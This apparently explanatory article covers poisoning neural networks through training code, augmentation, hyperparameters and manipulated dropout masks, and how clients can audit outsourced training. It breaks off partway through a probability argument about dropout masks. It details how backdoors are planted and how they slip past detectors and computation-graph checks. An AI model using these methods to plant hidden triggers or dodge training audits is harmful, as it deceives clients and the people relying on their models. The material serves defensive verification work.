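# Poisoning a model through training code and randomness, and verifying a training run

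## The parts of a training run and who can tamper with them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training is the search for good weights. A program feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. Poisoning is tampering with this process so that the resulting model is worse or behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied poisoning through the training data at length, but Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, point to many other places to attack. The training program, its settings and its random choices also shape the weights, and someone who controls any of these can poison a model even if every training example is clean.

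The risk is easiest to see when one party trains a model for another. Suppose a company runs a photo-sharing site and wants a classifier that sorts uploads into ten categories, one of which is violent images that the site must block. The company has 50,000 labelled photographs and a training script but no suitable hardware, so it sends both to a cloud provider and receives a file of weights some days later. It tests the model on photographs it had kept back, finds the accuracy acceptable and deploys it. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes a similar case in which inappropriate images flood the site the next day, although the model had passed every check.

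Here, the company that wants the model is the client, the provider that runs the training is the trainer, and a third party that checks the run is the auditor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses the same three roles and adds a judge, who settles disputes between the trainer and the auditor but can recompute only a small piece of the training.

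### One step of training

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights a short distance the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta \, \ell\big(f(a_{t,i}(x_i);\ \theta_t, m_t),\ y_i\big)$$

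Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, and $B_t$ is the batch of $b$ examples. Each example is a photograph $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. The function $f$ is the network, $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The symbols $a_{t,i}$ and $m_t$ stand for two random alterations, augmentation and dropout. With batches of 100, one pass through the company's photographs takes 500 steps, and a hundred passes take 50,000.

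Before the first step, the program needs starting weights $\theta_0$. They have to be random, because units that start identical receive identical gradients and never learn different things. One common method draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer; for 512 inputs that is 0.0625. The program then shuffles the photographs and splits them into batches. As it loads each photograph, it may crop, flip or recolour it at random, which is called augmentation and gives the network more variety than the dataset holds.

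Dropout layers sit in the middle of the network and are used to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. During training, a dropout layer with rate $r$ sets each unit's output to zero with probability $r$ and multiplies the remaining outputs by $1/(1-r)$, which keeps each unit's average output unchanged. At a rate of 0.5, the default in the PyTorch framework, about half the outputs become zero and the rest double. The dropout mask records which units the layer set to zero for one batch. After training, the layer passes everything through unchanged.

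The last part is the optimizer, the code that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above is the simplest version. Many optimizers also keep a running average of past gradients, so a checkpoint (a copy of the run saved partway through) usually has to include this optimizer state as well as the weights.

Code, settings and randomness enter at different points along this path. A hyperparameter is a setting someone chooses before training, such as the batch size. The last column of the table draws on *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), which catalogues what an attacker could gain from each random draw.

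| Point in the run | Code | Hyperparameter | Random draw | Possible harm from a manipulated draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Initialisation recipe | Scale of the distribution | One value per weight | Slower training, lower accuracy |
| Batches | Shuffling and loading | Batch size | Order of the examples | Slower training, a backdoor, unequal accuracy across groups |
| Augmentation | List of transformations | Their strength | Crop, flip or colour shift per image | Wrong answers on chosen inputs, with accuracy intact |
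| Dropout | Choice of units to drop | Dropout rate | One mask per batch | Neglect of certain classes |
| Update | Loss and optimizer | Learning rate | Usually none | Leaked training data, where privacy depends on added noise |

Almost all of this randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a deterministic algorithm that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. If the company's network has a dropout layer of 4,096 units, that layer alone needs about 20 billion draws over the 50,000 steps, and all of them follow from the seed. An auditor who has the seed can therefore regenerate every draw. But as Prabhu and colleagues note, an attacker who obtains it can also work out the starting weights, the batch order and the dropout masks.

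### The training specification

A check needs something to check against. The training specification is the full declaration of a run, and it can be written as a tuple:

$$S = (C, D, H, \theta_0, s, E)$$

The parts of a training run are the code, the data, the hyperparameters, the starting weights, the seed, and the software and hardware environment. The starting weights may be specified by a file, as when the company fine-tunes an existing model, or by a rule for generating them from the seed.

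Clients tend to declare the first three entries and leave the others to the trainer. Without a seed, though, the specification fits an enormous number of models, one for each possible outcome of the random draws, and an attacker can choose among them. Yuan and colleagues attribute their attack to this gap. Outsourced training services promise nothing about their random choices, so nobody can say what would make a particular dropout mask malicious.

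Even seeded random draws depend on the environment. PyTorch uses different PRNG algorithms on CPUs and GPUs, so a seed determines the sequence only if the device is also specified.

### Two kinds of nondeterminism

Two honest runs of the same script can end in different weights for two unrelated reasons. The first is seeded randomness, the draws from the PRNG. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) states the usual rule that a fixed seed gives reproducible results if everything else in the environment stays the same. The second is numerical variation. Even with the same seed, hardware can add rounded numbers in a different order from run to run, which produces small differences.

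Experiments have separated the randomness in the training algorithm from the randomness added by hardware. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared the predictions of models from five repeated runs while holding one source of randomness after another constant. On a CPU, removing the training algorithm's randomness eliminated disagreement between the models. Some disagreement remained on the parallel hardware normally used for training. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) fixed the seeds for starting weights and batches, trained image classifiers on one type of GPU, and still got different models.

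Deterministic software settings reduce variation between training runs but don't always eliminate it. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a deterministic implementation that gave the same result every time on one GPU and a different but equally repeatable result on another. Srivastava and colleagues found the same across three GPU types with identical software versions, seeds and deterministic settings. They also warn that models that differ in this way can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions.

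An auditor has to treat seeded randomness and numerical variation differently. Seeded draws should match the declared seed exactly, so a dropout mask that does not follow from it is evidence that the run departed from its specification, through malice or a bug. However, a trainer who can choose the seed freely can try many and keep a favourable one. Machines can round differently, so a numerical mismatch proves nothing by itself. The auditor must either force both machines to round alike or set a tolerance, the largest difference to accept as numerical variation. If the auditor sets a tolerance, an attacker may try to keep the damage within it.

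### Who can tamper, and why

Yuan and colleagues name three kinds of attacker: someone who corrupts software the training depends on, a rogue employee of the provider, and the provider itself.

An attacker who tampers with third-party code never has to meet the client or the trainer. Machine-learning scripts are short because they rely on other people's code. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the example of Google Translate, whose engineers replaced 500,000 lines of code with 500 by building on the TensorFlow framework, which itself contained 2.5 million. Frameworks and libraries also depend on other packages. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, a Hugging Face library widely used to train language models. The popular general-purpose package requests had 14, and no package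 from the leading Linux projects in the comparison had more than 150.

Yuan and colleagues conservatively assume that an attacker who has replaced just the dropout layer can only choose which units to drop and may not see the labels of the photographs. Python does not enforce these limits. Gao and colleagues show that an imported package shares memory with the program that imported it and can read or overwrite that program's variables; one of their demonstrations changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0. A client should therefore assume that one compromised package among the 305 can reach the whole training process.

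One such compromise occurred between 25 and 30 December 2022, when people who used pip to install the nightly (experimental) build of PyTorch on Linux also received a malicious package named torchtriton. According to the statement PyTorch published at the time, the attacker had uploaded it to the public Python package index under the same name as a genuine PyTorch dependency, and pip gave the public index precedence. When a program imported the package, a hidden binary collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries. Stable releases were unaffected. The attack did not poison models, and none of the listed behaviour affects weights or training.

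Later cases follow the same pattern. In April 2026, two releases of PyTorch Lightning, a training framework, turned out to contain what appeared to be code for stealing credentials, according to the project's advisory, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (OSV, 2026). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes credential theft through a library that connects programs to language models. These incidents show that attackers can reach a training machine this way, but not that anyone has done so to poison a model, and theft is the simpler motive. Still, the lack of known poisoning cases is weak reassurance. Theft usually leaves traces that ordinary security tools look for, such as odd network traffic, while code that only changes a calculation inside the training program may leave none.

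A rogue employee with administrator rights can see the data, the labels and the whole pipeline, and can swap one component for another. The employee has to avoid detection by colleagues, who may notice a changed script sooner than a changed library routine. In August 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The company said the rumoured losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars), alleging that he or she had tampered with code in a research project out of anger over how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). The sabotage affected the employer's own work, but the same access would also let an employee tamper with a client's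 model.

The provider can tamper with the most, since it controls the machines and whatever logs the client receives from them. It also has commercial reasons to cheat that have little to do with poisoning. It can stop training early to save computing time, or slow training down to bill for more of it. Yuan and colleagues mention a start-up that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019, accusing it of degrading the performance of the start-up's model. A provider also needs deniability more than an outsider does, which makes random choices attractive to tamper with, because a harmful dropout mask could always have come up by chance.

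The crudest attack ruins the whole model. The company would notice this in its first test, but only after losing the time and money spent on training. Damage to a single class is harder to notice. If the ten categories are equally common and the model stops recognising violent images altogether, overall accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points; with a hundred categories, it falls by at most one. An attack can also harm one class without lowering overall accuracy. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, Yuan and colleagues did this through dropout alone, cutting the precision of one class from 81.7% to 47.1%. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's images that the model catches. A client who checks both for every class would notice this attack.

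Such a client would probably not catch a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. For example, the model might pass any photograph as harmless if it has a small coloured square in the corner. The company's tests would not reveal this, because none of its test photographs has the square.

### Three questions a check may answer

Since testing the finished model can miss so much, the client has to look at how the model came about. "Was the training honest?" is too loose a question for that purpose, and it splits into three:

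1. Is the specification good? Would the declared code, data and settings, run exactly as written, give an acceptable model?
2. Was the specification the one that the trainer executed?
3. Is the delivered model the output of that run?

A failure in any one part of a training run can leave the company with a bad model. The company's own script may import a corrupted dropout layer. The provider may run a sound script for sixty passes instead of a hundred, or train faithfully and then alter the weights before sending the file.

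Meiklejohn and colleagues mark eight points of attack on the way from source code to the user of a model, and most of them affect only one of the specification, the training run and the delivery. Unauthorised changes to the source corrupt the specification. Training from modified source, or compromising the training process, makes the run depart from the specification. A modified upload or a compromised model hub can deliver a different model from the one the run produced. Compromised dependencies are harder to classify, as the PyTorch incident shows. The genuine and malicious torchtriton packages shared a name, so a specification that listed packages only by name would have matched both. An auditor could not have told whether the specification was bad or the trainer had departed from it. A cryptographic hash of the package file, a short fingerprint of its exact contents, would have distinguished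 the two packages.

If training were exactly repeatable, the auditor could answer the second and third questions together by running the declared training again, which is called a replay, and comparing the resulting weights with the delivered file. If they matched, the client would have exactly the model it ordered, and the trainer's conduct would hardly matter. Because numerical variation prevents exact repetition, the auditor has to examine checkpoints from along the run and judge whether each could have come from the one before. No replay, exact or approximate, can answer the first question, because a script that imports a corrupted dropout layer can produce the same poisoned model on the auditor's machine as on the trainer's.

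## Checking training code and hyperparameters before the run

Replaying a training run reproduces any flaws in its specification, so someone has to examine the code and settings before training starts. The best-studied place for a harmful change is the loss computation, which measures how wrong the network's answers are and so determines every weight update. An attacker who controls it can decide what the model learns without changing any training images.

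### A second objective in the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only the loss computation. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance, knowing the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the training data, the hyperparameters, the running program or the finished model. The attack suits a contributor to an open-source library, and ordinary testing is unlikely to catch it. In the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub at the time, the tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

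An honest program computes one loss for each batch, $\ell_m$, for the main task. The altered program also makes copies of training examples with the trigger added, gives them the attacker's label, and computes a second loss, $\ell_{m^*}$, on the copies. It then returns a weighted sum, which the rest of the program treats as an ordinary loss:

$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2 \ell_{ev}$$

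The last term is optional and penalises the model for traits that backdoor detectors look for. In the photo company's case, $\ell_m$ would reward sorting photographs correctly, and $\ell_{m^*}$ would reward labelling any photograph with the coloured square in the corner as harmless. The 50,000 photographs on disk stay clean during training.

The two objectives conflict because they require different answers for the same picture. The model never learns the backdoor if its weight is too low, but too high a weight reduces the main accuracy, which the client would notice. A blind attacker cannot tune the weights by trial and error, so the code computes them during training, using a standard method for teaching one network several tasks. It picks non-negative weights that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. A task with a large gradient therefore tends to get a small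 weight, so neither task dominates. In a test on reading two-digit numbers, with two backdoors planted at once, the main accuracy was 96.0% with this method, 94.5% with fixed equal weights, and 95.8% for a model with no backdoor.

The main results are on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A model trained from scratch reached 65.3% accuracy with or without the backdoor. The backdoored model labelled 99% of the images with the trigger as "hen", the label the attacker had picked. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an existing model instead, a single-pixel trigger worked just as well and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

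Other backdoors did more than force one label. A model for counting the faces in a photograph learned to identify four particular people when one pixel was switched off, with 62% accuracy. A classifier of film reviews learned to rate a review as positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. Any reviewer who mentions him triggers the backdoor, so nobody has to tamper with the input.

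Detectors that examine the finished model did not help. One of the best known, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to a given class, and flags a class if its patch is unusually small. When the attack included an evasion term that made the model resist small patches, the backdoored model passed, though its accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The attack uses extra time and memory, but to notice this the company would have to know how much a clean run should use on the same hardware with the same batch size. The attacker can also keep the overhead down by attacking only some batches.

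### Comparing computation graphs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a different check, which examines the training program instead of the model. To calculate gradients, a framework such as PyTorch keeps a computation graph, a record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss. A second objective needs another pass through the network, which adds branches to the graph. An expert therefore builds and inspects the honest program's graph once, signs it, and publishes it with the model's code. The program compares the graph attached to the loss with the signed one at every training step, because an attack on only a fraction of the steps can succeed. Counting calls to loss functions would not be enough, because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling them.

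The check assumes that the attacker can modify only the loss computation and cannot tamper with the signed graph. The first assumption now looks weak. Gao and colleagues showed that any imported package can overwrite the variables of the program that imported it, so a compromised package could presumably alter the optimizer or the comparison itself.

Later attacks have also bypassed the check. The dropout attack of Yuan and colleagues changes which units a layer drops but not the layer's operations, so the graph should still match. Backdoors in augmentation code alter a photograph before it reaches the network, so the change happens outside the model's graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves conceded that the check would miss code that updated the model without changing the graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do this.

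The evidence for the check is limited too. The paper describes a prototype and shows how the graphs of an honest and a backdoored model differ, but gives no false-alarm rate. A routine framework upgrade could change the graph, and an expert would then have to inspect it again. The comparison is still worth making because it tests directly for an extra objective in the loss, which is a serious attack, but a matching graph is weak evidence about anything else.

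### Backdoors in augmentation code

Augmentation code is an obvious place to hide a change because it is meant to alter training images at random, and many projects take it from outside libraries without reading it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents three attacks on different kinds of transform, all of which leave the original dataset clean.

The simplest attack uses an ordinary transform as the trigger. For example, the routine rotates some images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to the attacker's class, so the model learns to assign rotated images to that class. Rotation, colour inversion and blurring all worked almost perfectly on three standard image sets. A vertical flip was harder for the networks to recognise and lowered accuracy by up to 3.2 points.

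The second attack uses a generator, a neural network that produces new training images from existing ones. Rance and colleagues trained the generator to turn some pictures of one class into pictures of another class with the trigger added, while the routine kept the original labels. The malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights, so the code looks normal.

AugMix, the basis of the third attack, is a published method that blends several randomly transformed versions of an image in random proportions. The malicious version searches for proportions that make a clean batch move the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch full of triggers would. Unmodified AugMix could have produced each of the resulting images, and each label is correct.

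| Attack | Accuracy on clean images, without and with the backdoor | Inputs with the trigger given the attacker's label | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered loss (ImageNet, trained from scratch) | 65.3% / 65.3% | 99% | Extra loss terms in the code, extra branches in the graph |
| Rotation (CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes) | 94.4% / 94.7% | 100% | Code that changes labels, wrong labels after augmentation |
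| Generator (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 99.3% / 83.3% | 99.7% | Images that do not fit their labels, nothing in the code |
| AugMix (CIFAR-10, batches of 128) | 83.8% / 79.1% | 95.8% | A search procedure in the code, slower training, normal images and labels |

The generator figures come from the best of three settings. On a harder set of handwritten characters, the same attack lowered accuracy by 31 to 58 points, a drop any client would notice. The rotation attack is more worrying because it doesn't lower accuracy, and a reviewer who doesn't look at the augmented images has little reason to suspect it. Checking labels isn't enough either, because some honest methods, such as CutMix, combine two pictures and change the label accordingly. Rance and colleagues hid a backdoor in CutMix with over 99% success on CIFAR-10.

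A reviewer therefore has to read the augmentation code and look at a sample of its output. Any trained network inside the pipeline, such as an image generator, needs the same scrutiny as a model from an unknown source.

An attacker can also alter training code to learn what was in the training data, rather than to make the model give wrong answers. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes a modified training program that adds secret samples, and the trained model's behaviour on those samples reveals whether a given record was in the training data. The attack assumes that the malicious code runs in a secure environment, so protecting the machine does not prevent it.

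### Hyperparameters

A bad setting can do harm even if the code is sound. In one experiment in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019), lowering the learning rate from the default $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ slowed training and reduced accuracy. A change this crude is easy to catch by reading the configuration or testing the model.

Two learning rates in the same run are harder to spot. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest trainer who adds images with triggers to the training data and trains on them at a lower learning rate than on the clean images. The lower rate weakens the backdoor's signal, so the target class stands out less when Neural Cleanse compares the classes. When the rate for the triggered images was a hundredth of the clean rate, half of the backdoored models passed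 Neural Cleanse.

That result comes from ten models at each setting, all trained on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues also aimed to detect any backdoor that works more often than chance, so a model that goes undetected may carry a fairly weak one. The learning rate only hid the backdoor, which the altered images had created. Still, the trainer could hide it without a special evasion term, using only a learning rate that the client never sees. Jia and colleagues propose having several providers train the same stretch of the run and comparing the results, which belongs with approximate replay.

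The most systematic measurements come from federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and a server averages their updates into one shared model. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) ran four published backdoor attacks with 10% of participants malicious and varied the honest participants' hyperparameters. The table shows how far each attack's highest achievable backdoor accuracy fell, in percentage points.

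| Change in the honest participants' settings | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes over local data from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Training collapsed in some runs |
| Momentum (weight on past gradients) from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
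| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Some of these gains come with lower accuracy on the main task, which fell by up to 24.8 points with the higher momentum. Weight decay did little during the attack but made the backdoor fade much sooner afterwards. In a regression, the five settings together explained only about 19% of the variation in backdoor accuracy.

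Lachnit and Karame also found that the settings in 15 published attack papers were largely ad hoc. In the original evaluation of the A3FL attack, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant rate, accuracy on the backdoor after the attack was about 42% lower, and the backdoor lasted up to 79% less time. Someone who controls only the learning-rate schedule could use this effect to help an accomplice's backdoor survive.

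It is uncertain how far this applies to a single outsourced run, because larger honest updates compete with malicious ones in federated learning, but not in a run with only one trainer. *Mithridates* (2023) gives some reason to expect an effect in a single run too, since ordinary measures against overfitting, including controlling the learning rate, make a model less likely to learn a backdoor from a small part of its data.

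There is little direct evidence of attacks through hyperparameters alone. The 2019 experiment degraded a whole model, and in both 2025 papers the attacker can also use poisoned data or malicious participants. A learning rate or batch size seems unlikely to plant a trigger by itself, because neither refers to any particular input. Settings that single out particular inputs or classes, such as a separate loss weight for each class, deserve a closer look.

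### A procedure before training

The client should first list every direct and indirect dependency with its exact version and file hash, and configure the installer to refuse anything that does not match, such as the malicious torchtriton. For a script built on transformers, the list covers the 305 packages Gao and colleagues counted. But pinning does not catch a package that was already compromised when the client recorded its hash. A client who pinned a compromised PyTorch Lightning release would have installed the credential-stealing code every time. The list should also include trained components, such as an image generator. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points to CycloneDX, a standard for such inventories that now covers models and datasets.

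The next step is to record the configuration. A training program can take its settings from the script, a configuration file, the command line, environment variables and the defaults of each library. The company's script might set the learning rate, for example, but leave the weight decay to a library default that changes with the next upgrade. The record should therefore hold the fully resolved values in the program just before the first step, including complete schedules and any separate rates for different weights or examples. Written descriptions are a poor substitute. Where a paper and its source code differed, Lachnit and Karame took the settings from the code for their survey. The record commits the trainer to particular settings, but a dishonest trainer can leave out a second learning rate, so a later check has to establish whether the run kept to the recorded settings.

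The third step is to build the program reproducibly. Building turns source code into the packages or container image that the machine executes. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same output, bit for bit. A second party can then rebuild the program and confirm that it corresponds to the source the reviewers read. This method works for training programs much as it does for ordinary software, but it is harder to apply to the model. Although training takes the place of building in the supply-chain map of Meiklejohn and colleagues, numerical variation can keep a run from repeating bit for bit even when nobody has tampered with it.

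The client should then sign the entire result. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights or the container image, which leaves templates and other auxiliary files open to change. Signing and verifying the whole bundle blocks the paper's attack. For a training run, the bundle should contain the source, the list of hashes, the resolved configuration and the declared computation graph.

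Last, the client runs a few steps on a small batch and compares the actual graph with the declared one. This comparison has to continue during the real run, because malicious code can activate well into training.

### What a signature establishes

The three main tools for signing files and recording their origin are Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore ties a signature to an identity by having the signer log in through an existing account, and it records the signing in a log that anyone verifying the file can check. The in-toto framework records each step of a pipeline, who performed it, and which files went in and came out. SLSA sets graded requirements for how well a project protects its source and build process. Together they can show where a file came from and that it has not changed since a known party signed it.

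In machine learning, these tools are used mainly for model delivery. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue in a format that covers the hash of each file, but users who download them still have to check the signatures by hand. Meiklejohn and colleagues call model signing a first step that gives a basic notion of integrity.

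A valid signature does not show that the signed program is harmless. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got the project's own release pipeline to publish the packages without stealing the maintainers' passwords for the package registry, and the packages came with valid provenance records. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

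The SANS Internet Storm Center described this as the first documented attack on that registry to ship malware with valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, and noted that provenance proves only which pipeline built a package. SLSA (2026) objected, fairly, that the build platform had never met that level's isolation requirements. By SLSA's own account, though, the attestations were indistinguishable from genuine ones, so a client that only verified signatures would not have been protected.

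A better-isolated pipeline would still sign whatever its owner put into it. According to SLSA, its controls cannot directly stop a producer who deliberately writes malicious code, and users need some other basis for trust. A rogue employee who adds a second objective to the loss can have that code pinned, reproducibly built and signed like any other.

### How often reviewers find faults

The remaining option is for people or AI models to read the code, but recent measurements of how well this works are discouraging. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) gave 22 language models research papers and their code and asked where the two disagreed, which is close to checking a program against a declared specification. The best models found 46.7% of the 92 real discrepancies. About a quarter of these concerned the loss. The discrepancies were honest mistakes or omissions, so an undeclared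 loss term is a reason to ask questions but does not by itself establish an attack.

*Research sabotage in ML codebases* (2026) reports a test in which auditors looked for faults planted in nine research codebases. The best AI auditor identified the fault on its first suggestion 42% of the time, and people with AI assistance and about two hours managed 38%. Errors in the code's logic were easier to find than bad choices of settings or data, which is another reason to record every hyperparameter and justify the unusual ones. Most auditors were also too suspicious of code that had not been sabotaged, because real research code contains many odd choices.

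Both tests used models from early 2026 or before. Newer models may do better, and people given more than two hours probably would too. Meanwhile, the client can give the reviewer less code to read. Half of the codebases in *SciCoQA* were longer than 39,000 tokens (word fragments), which is a lot to search for one suspicious line. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov urged developers to review what each change adds, and a client can do the same by starting from a version that someone has already checked and reading only the differences.

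## Detecting manipulated dropout

The dropout attack of Yuan and colleagues passes a comparison of computation graphs because it changes only which units a dropout layer switches off. The layer still drops the declared fraction $r$ of units, and every output is either zero or the input multiplied by $1/(1-r)$. In the paper's opening story, the client logs the inputs and outputs of the core operations and finds nothing wrong, because normal dropout could have produced each of those values.

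The attacker breaks only the assumption that the units to drop are picked at random, and doing so without examining the data does little harm. Yuan and colleagues first tried always dropping the first half of the images in each batch. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 79.4% after 12 passes through the data, a loss that further training would soon make up. In all four of their working attacks, the attacker examines the data before choosing what to drop.

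### The four attacks

The min activation attack needs only the layer's inputs, which it sorts so that it can drop the largest. Training does not update the weights of a dropped unit, and the units with the largest values probably carry most of the information that distinguishes the classes. The attacked models' accuracy ended up close to random guessing. The attack needs a high dropout rate, because at lower rates enough of the strong units stay active for the model to learn. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy recovered only when the rate fell to 0.1.

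The sample dropping attack also needs the labels. It drops every unit for images of a target class, so the model learns almost nothing from them, and it drops fewer units for the other images to make up the difference. Suppose the photo company's dropout rate is 0.5 and violent images make up 10% of a batch. The rate for the remaining images is then

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.1}{1 - 0.1} \approx 0.444$$

With 100 photographs and 4,096 units, the layer handles 409,600 values. The attack drops all 40,960 that belong to violent images and about 163,840 of the others. The total is about 204,800, or half, so the attack passes a check on the overall dropout rate.

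The attack works as long as the target class's share of the batch is smaller than the dropout rate. Dropping only some of the target's units is less effective. When 90% of them were dropped, recall on MNIST almost returned to normal, but on both CIFAR datasets it stayed below normal even when only 70% were dropped.

The subtler neuron separation attack reserves a tenth of the layer's units and keeps them off for nearly every image. They are on only for a few images of the target class, while the rest of the layer is off, so they learn to always predict that class. Once training ends and dropout stops, they bias every prediction slightly towards the target class, while the normally trained units keep most other predictions correct. On CIFAR-10, about six images over the whole run were enough. Training the reserved units only on the other classes instead makes the model less likely to predict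 the target class. Yuan and colleagues cut one class's recall on CIFAR-10 by 50% this way, with little change in overall accuracy.

The table shows results for the first three attacks, with the figure from honest training before the figure from the attacked run. The target class is the digit 0 in MNIST, planes in CIFAR-10 and apples in CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Dataset | Overall accuracy | Target recall | Target precision |
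|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min activation | MNIST | 97.4% / 12.1% | No single target | No single target |
| | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% / 10.5% | | |
| | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% / 1.0% | | |
| Sample dropping | MNIST | 97.4% / 88.0% | 98.9% / 0.5% | Undefined if the class is never predicted |
| | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% / 74.4% | 84.5% / 0% | |
| | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% / 59.7% | 80.2% / 0% | |
| Neuron separation | MNIST | 97.4% / 97.2% | 98.9% / 99.5% | 97.9% / 95.6% |
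| | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% / 81.3% | 84.5% / 95.0% | 84.6% / 65.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% / 61.2% | 80.2% / 98.0% | 81.7% / 47.1% |

In the last row, precision falls by 34.6 points while overall accuracy stays about the same. For every 100 apples in a balanced test set, the honest model labels about 98 pictures as apples, 18 of them wrongly. The attacked model labels 208 as apples, 110 of them wrongly. With 100 classes, those errors are a small share of all predictions, and the attacked model gains some accuracy by finding nearly all the real apples.

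However, the neuron separation figures for attacked and honest models are not directly comparable. The attacked figures come from the run, out of five, that lost the least overall accuracy, while the honest figures are averages over five runs. Yuan and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also train several times and deliver the model that suits them best. That is reasonable for a provider with spare hardware, but much less so for someone who has slipped a bad package into a single run. The best honest run on CIFAR-100 reached 61.9% accuracy, slightly above the attacked model.

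The blind neuron separation attack doesn't need labels. Images of the same class tend to produce similar values just before a classifier's last layer, so the attacker can group the images in a batch by these values. When a group has at least ten images, the attack passes ten of them to the reserved units, and it does this only once. The attacker can't choose the class without outside information, such as one image whose label is known.

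Yuan and colleagues tested the blind attack in 12 runs on CIFAR-10, each attacking during a different pass. In six runs, the target's precision fell by more than 25 points and overall accuracy fell by 4.1 to 9.4 points. In the other six, the damage to precision was smaller, and in one of those the model favoured a class other than the most common one in the group. It therefore seems hard for an attacker without labels to do serious damage to one class unnoticed.

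### How far the results carry over

All of these models were small, and their training runs were short. The CIFAR-100 network trained for 20 passes and reached 60.9% accuracy. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues report about 73% on the same data with ResNet18, a common network. Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger models and datasets are more vulnerable, because the damage grew from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. But the network, the data and the length of training all changed together, so the trend could have another cause. Yuan and colleagues attacked only the last dropout layer in each network and left other positions for later work.

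Yuan and colleagues published their code and a script to repeat their experiments, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. Prabhu and colleagues discuss the attack without rerunning it; their own test attack tampers with the starting weights. They consider the dropout attack less covert than attacks on the seed or on a dependency, because the attacker has to change the framework itself. Yuan and colleagues concede that their implementation takes about as much effort as modifying the framework. If an outsider swaps the dropout layer after the client has recorded file hashes, the hashes should reveal the change, but they don't protect against a provider that controls the machine.

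### What a record of the masks would show

Any mask could have come up by chance, which is why Yuan and colleagues call the attack deniable, but some masks are so unlikely that chance is not a serious explanation. If each unit is dropped independently with probability $r$, the probability that $k$ particular units are all off for one image is $r^k$. In a layer of 512 units, a reserved tenth is 51 units, and at a rate of 0.5

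$$P = 2^{-51} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-16}$$

or about one in 2.3 quadrillion.

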